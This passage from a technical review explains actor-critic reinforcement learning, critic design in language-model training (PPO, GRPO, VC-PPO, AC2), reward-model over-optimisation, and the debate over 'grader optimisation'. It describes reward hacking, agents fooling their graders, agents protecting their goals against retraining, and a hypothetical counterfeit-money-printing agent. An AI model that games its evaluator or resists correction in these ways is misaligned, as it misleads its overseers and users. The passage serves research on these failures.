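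Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture, (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the long-run value of each state under the best policy and β is the weight on value. With Van Roy's numbers, the intermediate state's value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's, and a β of about 0.13 is enough to mislead the optimiser. They prove that any fixed β above zero leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The danger is greatest when the agent can't return often to high-reward states but can easily stay in states that merely lead to them.

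This kind of reward function can arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. A person comparing two short clips of a game may prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and people also take the future into account, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

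The actor learns from changes in the critic's estimates, so an ordinary critic does not cause this problem just by giving such states a high value. If an agent stands still in a state with a value of 9 and receives no reward, the error δ is 0.999 × 9 − 9 = −0.009, so standing still becomes slightly less likely. If a designer instead used that value as a reward, the agent would receive 9 at every step. In the training levels, the CoinRun critic's high estimates near the wall correctly predicted that the coin was close, so it would also be a mistake to read them as a wish to be there.

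Using the advantage as a reward would be safer in principle. Under the best policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent can't gain by lingering. Bradley Knox and colleagues made this point in 2024 work cited by Marklund and colleagues, but they also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Choosing levels that reveal the wrong goal

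The CoinRun result suggests remedying goal misgeneralisation by training on levels where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the intended goal, but designers may not know what the proxy is. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether an adversary could find such levels automatically.

Ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible result can therefore produce this agent, which may then fail almost everywhere in use.

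Their alternative is based on *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. In a level where the agent goes to an empty corner, regret can be close to 1, however rare such levels are. An adversary that selects levels with high regret will keep selecting these until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is at most a small amount ε above the lowest achievable, its average return will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of those levels.

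The comparison of the two approaches used PPO agents in three grid worlds. When levels were drawn at random, about 10% had to be revealing to prevent the failure in the corner maze and in a version of keys and chests. About 1% was enough in a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The adversarial methods worked with 1% in the corner maze. The most advanced one, which also edited levels and used the best possible return in each, prevented the failure in all three environments even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was revealing.

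In practice, a training program has to estimate the best possible return, and the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever obtained in the level. If the agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, its estimated regret for opening one is 0, while its true regret is 2. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse in keys and chests than drawing levels at random.

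The adversary also needs access to revealing levels. If the original levels include none, replaying the hardest ones can't help, although an editing method can still succeed if its edits can move the cheese away from the corner. And the reward has to be correct in the levels the adversary finds. If it is given for reaching the top of a ladder, more levels with ladders won't teach the agent to fetch the key.

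## Actors and critics in the training of language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning the model is the actor, which researchers usually call the policy. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. In CoinRun the game issued the reward, but a written answer needs a grader, such as a network trained on people's preferences or a program that checks the result.

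### The four networks in a PPO update

Developers first used PPO to train chatbots on human preferences. That recipe involves four networks, and one update runs as follows:

1. The *policy* writes an answer to each question in a batch.
2. The *reward model* reads each finished answer and gives it a score. Developers train this network beforehand on people's choices between answers, then keep it fixed.
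3. The *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The training program subtracts a penalty of β ln(π/π_ref) per token, where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference.
4. The *critic* estimates the expected return at every token, and generalised advantage estimation turns the rewards and estimates into an advantage for each token.
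5. PPO adjusts the policy using these advantages, and the critic learns from the returns.

The logarithms in step 3 add up, on average over the policy's own answers, to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 2 points, β is 0.1, and the answer is 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is about 0.1 × 10 = 1, which lowers the answer's score from 2 points to 1.

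The reward model and the critic both output a single number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the fixed reward model provides a stable objective, while the critic has to track a changing policy.

Some tasks, such as mathematics, need fewer networks because a simple program can replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with the correct one. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used such a checker and set the KL penalty to zero, which left only the policy and the critic. They removed the penalty because they thought a policy could not exploit a rule-based reward the way it can exploit a reward model.

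### How GRPO replaces the critic

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic as well. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the group's standard deviation. PPO's clipped objective then uses this advantage for every token in the answer.

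Suppose the policy generates four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three answers had been correct, each would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

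The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, so the advantages in the example are 0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by σ gives more weight to questions whose rewards vary little. In a group of 16 answers, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87, but if eight are correct, each gets 1. Without the division, these advantages are 0.94 and 0.5.

GRPO still uses a kind of value estimate, because the group's average reward estimates the value of the first state, which is the question before the policy has written anything. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a related finding that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. GRPO calculates the group average from actual rewards for fresh answers, without a learned value network whose errors could persist from one update to the next. But the average is noisy in a small group and doesn't estimate the value of states in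 the middle of an answer.

A critic could assign credit to the parts of an answer separately. Suppose one of the wrong answers contains several pages of good reasoning, which raise its chance of success from 25% to 90%, and then a slip that reduces the chance to 0. With λ = 0, a perfect critic gives the good reasoning a total advantage of 0.65 and the slip −0.9. These add up to −0.25, the same as Dr. GRPO's advantage for that answer. GRPO can't separate the two parts, so it makes the good reasoning less likely along with the slip.

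### Why long reasoning is hard for a critic

Models that solve difficult problems often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. When Yuan and colleagues trained such a model with ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and its results got worse. They traced this to two problems with the critic.

One problem is that developers commonly start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. The critic's estimate therefore rises as the text gets longer, even if the reasoning makes no progress. PPO treats each rise as better-than-expected performance by the policy. The bias accumulates along the answer and is largest for the earliest tokens, so the policy learns to favour them over later ones and produces shorter answers.

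The other problem was that the final reward barely affected the training targets for early tokens. With the usual λ of 0.95, the reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so almost all of the critic's target at that point comes from its own estimates.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), first trains the critic on answers from a frozen policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a slightly lower value for the actor's advantages. Yuan and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Using λ = 1 for the actor as well reduced VC-PPO's score to 29.4%, so relying partly on the critic's estimates helped when the critic was trained this way.

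*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, adjusts the actor's λ to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl),

where l is the number of tokens and α is a constant. With α = 0.5 and an answer of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.9998, and the final reward still has a weight of about 0.14 at the first token. VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, over 10 points more than the best earlier result without a critic on the same base model. It also borrowed several techniques from critic-free methods, including sampling groups of answers, so the critic can't take all the credit.

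Later work found problems that these repairs don't solve. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped answers at 19 intermediate points and had the policy finish them at least 128 times from each point. The share of successes directly estimates the state's value. This share often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly changed, which Li and colleagues call *value flattening*.

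They attribute it partly to the critic's training target, which at λ = 1 is the same final reward R at every token. For an answer of T tokens with estimates vₜ and an average estimate of v̄, the critic's squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)².

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within an answer. Suppose that the true chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the answer turns out to be correct. Predicting 0.2 and then 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.34, but predicting 0.5 both times gives 0.25. Over many continuations from the same two states, the correct predictions would have the lower average error. In practice, a policy almost never generates the same long partial answer twice, so the critic is usually trained on one outcome per state. Neighbouring states also differ by only one token, so training on all of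 them mostly repeats the same update.

Li and colleagues address this problem by training the critic at only three or four well-separated points in each answer. On seven mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 45.6% on average, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over PPO was only 2 percentage points. Training the critic at three randomly chosen points did no better than ordinary PPO, so the spacing seems to matter as well as the number.

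A critic may also need to reason before it estimates a value. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to evaluate one fixed policy. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply with the random seed. Shan and colleagues point to theoretical work on decision problems whose values probably can't be computed in a single pass through a network of fixed depth, however large it is. Their own critic writes out some reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its accuracy improved more with size, and the policies trained with it were better in the long run.

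The critic's input also includes a note about the policy's size and average success rate. Without enough information about the policy, even GPT-5 was poor at predicting whether the policy would succeed. A good critic therefore needs information about the policy as well as a general ability to recognise good mathematics.

The way training handles unfinished answers can disrupt a critic's training. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found that if training discards answers that reach the length limit, the policy learns to do well only on the answers it completes, and the number of unfinished ones can grow. They use the unfinished answers to train the critic but not the actor. *Start Classifying* (2026) instead changes how the critic represents values, replacing the usual squared-error training with classification.

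### When a critic is worth its cost

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Which method did better depended largely on the batch size, the number of answers or episodes per update. A critic reduces noise, which matters most in small batches, but its errors don't shrink as the batch grows.

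In one set of runs on long command-line tasks, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about a quarter of the computation. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. These figures come from one training run per setting. On simulated control tasks, agents whose critic served only as a baseline scored almost the same as agents whose critic also supplied a little of the advantage estimate, so noise reduction seems to account for most of the critic's benefit there.

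A critic also reduces the number of answers that training has to sample, because it can evaluate one answer without comparing it with others. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) report that their critic-based method, using only one answer per question, matched or beat a group-based method. Because the critic is used only in training, it can be given the correct answer or the marking scheme, which the policy never receives.

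Despite these results, most published systems use no critic or give it a limited role. Wei and colleagues say that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, appeared in 2025. One exception is *T1* (2026), which trains a model for command-line tasks using PPO and a separate critic as large as the policy. But it sets λ to 1, so the critic serves only as a baseline. These published examples do not establish what commercial laboratories do in systems whose training methods they keep private.

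*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in the other direction, towards relying on the critic. Its method, AC2, cuts an old answer at a random point and has the policy write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic scores the end of each unfinished continuation, and the advantage is that score minus the group's average. The policy can therefore learn from a problem even if none of these continuations receives a reward.

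AC2 uses the critic only on problems that the policy has solved at least once and where the critic's recent errors have been small. A quarter of the groups on these problems still run to the end, which provides real rewards to test the critic against. On olympiad-level proofs, AC2 scored 20.6% to GRPO's 18.5%, and it passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for writing answers. Wen and colleagues also tried a version without the full-length runs. When they removed the check on individual problems from that version, learning stalled and the score began to fall. On problems where AC2 uses the critic, training makes whatever the critic overrates more likely, as in DDPG.

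### The grader remains

Without a critic, there is one fewer learned estimate that a policy could exploit. A critic used only as a baseline was already fairly safe from exploitation, because its errors cancel out on average. Shan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer critics to *process reward models*, which score each step of the reasoning and add those scores to the reward, so that training directly favours any step the model scores too highly.

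In every version of the method, a reward model scores the policy's answers. GRPO raises the probability of answers with high scores, whether the scores are right or wrong. Random errors in the reward model's scores largely cancel over many questions. But if the model consistently overrates long answers, every batch pushes the policy towards longer answers.

The data a policy generates during training can correct errors in its critic, but not in its grader. When the policy produces an answer that the grader overrates, the answer gets a high reward, so the training data contain the same error. Correcting the grader requires information from outside the training loop, such as people's comparisons of new answers.

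*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured *over-optimisation*, in which the policy's score from the grader used in training keeps improving while the quality that the grader should measure declines. Because human judgements are expensive, the experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell.

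With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20. It is back to 0 at about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The KL penalty in PPO discourages a policy from going that far, but it holds back real improvements as well.

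*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, since the policy can still fit accidental features of the preference data. The best form of the law is still an open question. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

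Programs that check a final answer are harder to exploit, but they measure less. Yuan and colleagues' checker ignored the reasoning, so it gave full marks to a correct number reached by a faulty argument. Proofs have no final number to check, so Wen and colleagues used another language model as the judge. The judge had neither a model solution nor a marking scheme during training, but it had both when it graded the final tests. The test scores are therefore somewhat independent of the judge's mistakes in training, though the same model judged both times.

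### What a policy learns about its grader

A policy can exploit a flaw in its grader without representing that flaw. In Yuan and colleagues' first runs, the critic's bias led the policy to write shorter answers, although the policy never received the critic's estimates as input. Similarly, the falling gold score shows that the policy has come to produce answers the grader overrates, but not that it represents the grader.

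A language model could go further and reason explicitly about its score. Its training data includes text about exams, software tests and reinforcement learning, and its instructions may describe how its work will be judged. It could predict what the grader will accept and choose its answer accordingly. Evidence for this would have to come from its written reasoning, its activations, or changes in its behaviour when only the description of the grader changes.

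AC2 shows that a policy's network can learn to predict its grader's scores. The same weights serve as actor and critic, and the network acts as the critic when a prompt asks it to estimate the final score of a partial answer. Partway through training, its estimates for unfinished proofs were off by an average of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error fell as training continued. The network therefore holds usable information about which proofs the grader will accept. Wen and colleagues did not test whether it uses this information when it writes a proof without such a prompt.

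A policy can reason about its score without valuing the score for itself. A student may study the marking scheme to pass a course and become a nurse. Likewise, a model may treat the tests as evidence of what the user wants, or aim for a high score because its instructions ask for one. To find out whether a model values the score for itself, researchers could apply the test from *Discovering Agents* and remove the score's usual consequences. If the model kept changing its behaviour to raise the score when it no longer reflected the user's wishes or affected anything else, that would be evidence that the model valued the score for itself.

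## The dispute over agents that optimise evaluations

A system trained on a score may come to value the score itself, or it may only learn to act in ways that raised the score during training. AI safety researchers have argued about this distinction since 2022, mostly in online posts and comments. They largely agree on how actor-critic training works, but disagree about what goals it produces and whether designers should ever want an agent that aims for good evaluations.

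### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. Suppose a program gives a robot a reward of 1 each time it touches a diamond. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the touch, such as recognising a diamond and moving towards it. This update doesn't require the robot to represent the reward or to want it, so the trained robot may not optimise for reward.

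This fits the algorithms described earlier, since an actor normally receives no reward as input. It also fits CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin even though all its rewards in training had come from reaching it. But some networks receive their rewards as inputs, and the two-armed bandit player learns to use them.

Turner also appeals to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not make this their overriding aim. A related argument is that people learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet few devote their lives to maximising those signals. Paul Christiano considers the human comparison weak evidence because human brains contain much besides reinforcement learning, which may have a large effect on people's goals.

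Christiano's other objection is about exploration. An agent might learn to value completing its task if it never met a situation where reward and task completion differed, but he thinks this would require a reward that matched the task perfectly in practice. Another commenter gives the example of an AI trained on human feedback, which is less likely to end up valuing only the task if it can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which action the human will reward most.

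Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two. If reward and task completion occur together early in an agent's experience, the agent may come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants to complete the task and understands its own training may then avoid situations that would teach it to want something else. Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent could protect its goals before the designers have got them right.

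The type of training update also matters if an agent understands how training changes it. Suppose an agent likes raspberries but would earn more reward from blueberries. If training compares whole policies at the end of each episode, it keeps those that earn high reward, so collecting blueberries protects the agent's liking for raspberries. If training strengthens the thoughts that came before each reward, collecting blueberries could teach the agent to like them, so it should avoid them to keep its liking for raspberries. Byrnes thinks that Hubinger and colleagues mostly had the first kind of training in mind, while he assumes the second in his own argument.

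### Agents that aim for a high grade

Turner's other argument is about agents designed to pursue high evaluations. Suppose designers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train an actor whose only aim is to find plans with high grades. Turner calls this *grader optimisation*. If the training works, the actor pursues diamonds only as a way of getting high grades. It will choose a plan that tricks the grader into predicting an enormous number of diamonds over one that would actually produce a large number.

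He illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, the boy cares about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, while in the other he cares about working hard and behaving well. At first the two boys act alike. Over time, the first boy learns that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and rates plans higher if they involve being near the teacher. When he is far more intelligent, he discovers that writing certain meaningless symbols on a blackboard would raise her rating from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million. The second boy has no reason to look for such symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

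Under Turner's definition, an agent can score its plans without being a grader optimiser. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimiser, but he would be if his only aim in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. Turner also does not object to using a grader during training to produce an actor that values diamonds. Nor is he describing an actor that breaks into the grader's computer and changes the grade. The grader could be a hypothetical judgement, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it.

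The argument rests on the optimiser's curse. With the bell-curve errors used earlier, the highest score among a million equally good plans is about 4.9 too high on average. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give far more plans, 10²⁰, and a few might have errors much larger than a bell curve would produce. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent.

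Turner sees it as a warning sign that simple goals don't seem to help. A superintelligent actor could manipulate a grader for moving a single strawberry as easily as a grader for human welfare. He concludes that the design is at fault because it gives the actor an incentive to fool the grader. He thinks this incentive would remain even with more graders, or with a grader that became more intelligent along with the actor.

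He accepts some exceptions. A grader that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else can't mislead the actor, but then the designers have done the planning themselves. An actor with only a few possible actions also has few chances to find errors in the grader.

Experiments support the claim that strong optimisation finds a grader's errors. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the training score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, and TD-MPC2's planner chose plans that its critic overrated. But nobody has shown that either system wanted high grades. The problem can therefore arise without the motivation Turner describes, simply because training or planning selects for a high score. This makes his warning more widely relevant but weakens the contrast he draws with agents that have values of their own.

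### Values in place of grades

Turner's alternative is an agent like the second boy. In a story about the boy's school day, his friends start talking about a video game before a mathematics class, and he predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in class. He wants to work hard, so he looks for the cause of the predicted distraction and walks away from his friends. He has made a plan and judged it, but his aim throughout was to work hard, and approving of his own plan was a side effect.

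Turner argues that such an agent would avoid plans that might deceive its own judgement. If it wants diamonds and knows that its judgement is fallible, it has a reason not to spend time imagining arguments designed to trick it. A grader optimiser has the opposite incentive, because every error in its favour raises the grade. Turner also points out that people usually consider only a few plans and choose what to think about next using habits that have worked before.

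Turner doesn't claim that such an agent is immune to mistakes. A commenter suggested that the boy might read about brain surgery, decide that it could make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that the boy would have made the mistake without looking for it. He also thinks that an agent with several values could mislead itself. For example, its desire for luxury might lead it to plan to buy a golden laptop and tell itself that the purchase would help the economy.

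Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts much of the argument against grader optimisation as a warning, but objects to the conclusion that designers should prefer agents with direct values. He argues that any useful agent has to choose its actions very selectively, so the outcome will be bad if its standard for choosing is slightly wrong. In the example of the mother and her son, she still has to find a way to give him the right values. She might instead produce a boy who values difficult work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

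Shah describes how this could happen with diamonds. Suppose an agent in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, and the trainers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or suppose the trainers reward plans that the agent thinks of as making "pretty, transparent rocks". The plans do produce diamonds in training, but the agent might later fill the world with clear quartz. In both cases the agent pursues its own values and never tries to fool a grader.

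Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. If an agent lost one of them, such as a habit of adding diamonds to a plan whenever that was easy, it would still make diamonds in other ways. A grader optimiser is more fragile, because a single badly overrated plan can make it fail if the actor finds that plan. Shah answers that he is worried about agents that have learned a different value, not agents that have lost part of a good one. For example, an agent might learn to value making pictures of diamonds and use all its abilities to make them.

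A defender of Turner's position argues that grader optimisation needs both a grader that the actor can't exploit and an actor that aims for that grader's output, while an agent with direct values needs only the right aim. Such an agent can then use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes, as the boy does when he avoids distraction. The defender also points out that designers can train a value without defining it precisely. For example, people have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing its attempts.

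Shah thinks two small problems may be easier to solve than one large one. He also argues that a good grader could examine not only the finished plan but also the reasoning behind it, or even the actor's whole training history, and could reject any plan that made the actor more intelligent without improving the grader to match. A grader can also allow for uncertainty. If designers don't know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader can favour a plan that helps them decide, whereas an agent that already values diamonds has no such reason to wait.

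Shah asked for a story in which a grader optimiser fails and no similar failure could happen to an agent with direct values. CoinRun is a small example of such a failure in the second kind of agent. The reward was correct in every level, yet the agent learned to go right. But this mistake came from ordinary generalisation, and the agent showed no sign of searching for levels that would expose an error. This fits Turner's distinction between making mistakes and seeking them. Neither side can cite an experiment that compares equally capable agents of the two kinds.

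No one has tested whether a capable agent would protect its own judgement as Turner expects. The Sokoban network that walked in circles had learned to take more time when its plan was poor, a simple form of control over its own computation, but it showed no sign of detecting errors in how it evaluated success.

### Planning without exploiting errors

Christiano objects that if planning works well, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and advising them not to won't remove the danger. Systems may also learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban network did. Safety researchers therefore have to find ways to keep the benefits of planning without the risks.

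Christiano also thinks Turner's original argument mixes up two kinds of manipulation. An actor might change a real grader's output by acting in the world, for example by threatening the person who gives the grades. Or it might find a plan that a scoring procedure inside the agent overrates. Christiano sees no clear connection between the second kind and how open-ended the agent's task is. Turner answers that he means only the second kind, and that open-ended tasks make it worse because they allow many more plans. He says it is hard to construct a game position that could emotionally manipulate a human judge, while a real situation could play on the judge's fears and memories.

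Turner says he still wants agents to plan, but he objects to making the grade the goal and to searching every possible plan for the highest score. The computer engineer Wei Dai had argued that an AI which searched for the best plan would outcompete one which didn't. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending itself against the plans that would fool it. In his view, it would do better to leave large parts of the search space unexplored.

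Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because people consider few plans and still fall for cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter such ideas at least as often. Shah adds that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself protect against this kind of error, because the plans aren't random. If training has already shaped the actor to suggest plans that the grader overrates, even its first suggestion may be overrated. In DDPG, for example, the actor outputs a single action, which training has moved toward a higher critic score.

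A comparison with image generators suggests that a limited search could be safer when its candidates rarely include ones that fool the evaluator. Suppose a model trained on photographs of faces generates 10,000 images, and a classifier picks the five it scores highest as faces. Those five will probably still be faces, even if the classifier would give a higher score to some strange pattern of pixels, because the generator hardly ever produces such patterns. A search over all possible images would find them. The offline method BCQ similarly scores only actions that resemble those in its data.

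The protection depends on the generator. Choosing one image from 10,000 supplies only about 13 bits of selection, but a longer search might reach a pattern that the classifier misjudges. Staying close to familiar plans also rules out some good ones, such as an action better than anything in the data.

Experiments on simulated robots give Christiano's position some support. TD-MPC2 did worse on most tasks without its planner, so designers have a practical reason to keep the planner. Adding the same planner to MR.Q made its performance worse, but a version with more pessimistic value estimates performed well, so changes to the evaluation can reduce the harm. The results for KataGo are less encouraging, because newly trained attackers kept finding weaknesses after each defence.

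### Whose judgement defines an error

Byrnes thinks that Turner's contrast leaves out the designer. A designer who wants diamonds and the trained agent may have different ideas of what a diamond is. If so, the agent may find an easy way to make something that counts as a diamond only by its own standard. The designer will see this as exploiting an error, while the agent will see it as a clever way to make diamonds. An agent that carefully avoids deceiving itself would not reject the plan, because by its own values the plan involves no deception.

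Byrnes says that giving an agent direct values instead of a separate grader only moves the conflict. It is then between the agent and the designer, rather than between an actor and a grader inside the system. He also thinks Turner's objections apply mainly to simple graders that never change. A grader that compared a plan with a billion known examples and averaged the results might still work well even if some of the examples were wrong.

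In another comment, Byrnes separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

- An agent chooses the plans that its evaluation rates highly.
- An agent thinks about its own evaluation process and wants that process to produce a high rating.

He considers the first claim close to a tautology for people, because people do what they feel motivated to do. The second describes a hedonist who wants to feel good about his own thoughts and doesn't care how. Turner replied that they did not really disagree, since he had never objected to the first claim.

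The distinction resolves part of the dispute. TD-MPC2 fits the first description, because its planner chooses whatever sequence has the highest score, but nothing suggests that it represents its critic as an object in the world. Its failures therefore show the danger of a wrong evaluation but provide no evidence about agents that want high evaluations for their own sake. The definitions and the robot experiments do not settle Shah's remaining question of which kind of wrong evaluation is easier for designers to correct.

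### The counterfeit-money exchange

The online discussion *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* applies these arguments to particular designs. Two participants consider an agent that is meant to earn money by performing tasks. Because of a flaw in training, its critic rates counterfeit money at least as highly as real money. They agree that an agent that uses its critic in a tree search optimises its value function, and will make counterfeit money if the search finds a way. They disagree about an actor-critic agent that acts without a search.

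One participant holds that the critic optimised the actor during training, but that the actor does not seek high critic outputs. On this view, the actor responds to features of its situation that went with positive feedback in the past, such as whether it is making progress on a task. If the agent never made counterfeit money in training, the critic never reinforced doing so, and the high value the critic assigns to counterfeit money does not affect the actor's choices.

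The other participant replies that training passes a great deal of information from critic to actor, including information about the critic's errors. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, training will favour actions that lead to them, and the actor will develop internal features related to blueness. A sufficiently intelligent actor that later finds a bucket of blue paint might paint ordinary diamonds blue. The actor's picture of the critic would be imperfect, but there is no reason to expect those imperfections to cancel out the critic's errors.

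Each claim is true of some of the actor-critic couplings described earlier. Suppose the critic scores earning money at 10 and printing it at 12, although the reward for printing would be −10. Much depends on whether the agent had access to a printer during training.

In the first case, the agent's office contained a printer throughout training, but the agent never used it. With PPO at λ = 1 and complete episodes, the actor learns from the rewards that followed its own actions, so the critic's score of 12 has no effect. With a lower λ, the score enters the advantage estimate only if the actor happens to print some money. The actor then favours printing until the reward of −10 corrects the critic.

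The argument that the critic can't reinforce what the agent has never done fails for DDPG, because its actor can learn from the critic's estimates for actions the agent has never tried. Suppose the action is the share of time spent printing, and the critic's score rises steadily from 10 to 12 as that share grows. Updates on old data can then move the actor to printing all the time before the agent has printed a single note.

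If the printer appears only after training, even DDPG has no recorded states in which printing was possible. Training has not directly pushed its actor towards using the printer, so what the actor does depends on how that training generalises. A planner that uses the critic when acting lacks this protection. If its actor suggests printing 1% of the time and the planner draws 100 independent suggestions, at least one will involve printing with 63% probability. The planner will then choose to print, because the critic scores printing at 12 and the alternative at 10.

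| Design | Printer available in training but unused | Printer appears only after training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 1, complete episodes | The critic's error has no effect | The critic's error has no effect |
| PPO, lower λ | The error has no effect until the actor tries printing | No direct effect |
| DDPG | The critic's slope can move the actor towards printing before it has tried | No direct effect |
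| Planner that uses the critic | Prints money if the search considers it, until the critic learns from the result | Prints money if the search considers it, every time if engineers have frozen the critic |

The blue diamond example involves an error about objects the agent met in training. If the critic overrates states that contain a blue diamond, a PPO actor with λ below 1 is pushed slightly towards them, which could matter over many updates. But an agent that regularly collects blue diamonds also receives rewards that tend to correct the critic's estimates. The error is more likely to last if the reward for blue diamonds is itself too high. In that case the critic predicts the reward correctly, and an actor trained without a critic would learn the same preference.

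To paint diamonds blue, the actor would have to treat blueness as something to bring about by new means, which a habit of moving towards blue objects does not require. In the CoinRun wall test, the actor ran straight past the place where the critic's estimate was highest, which is evidence against a close match between actor and critic. The Sokoban network's internal planner also seems to use a different measure of success from the critic's. Both networks learned from advantage estimates based partly on real rewards, so these results can't show how much a DDPG actor absorbs from its critic.

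The same participants also argue about "liemonds", imaginary objects that the agent's value function can't distinguish from diamonds but that are much easier to make. The first participant expects the agent to go on making diamonds, because it learned in training how to find and produce them, and if it asks a jeweller or reads a geology book, it will learn about diamonds. In this participant's view, the agent would have a reason to investigate liemonds only if it set out to maximise its own score.

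The second participant expects any good planner to discover them. A person who values saving lives might decide to preserve people's heads, hoping to copy their minds into a computer later. Human evolution never rewarded such a plan, and a copied mind would have no genes, yet the idea follows naturally from the person's values. Making liemonds might seem equally natural to the agent.

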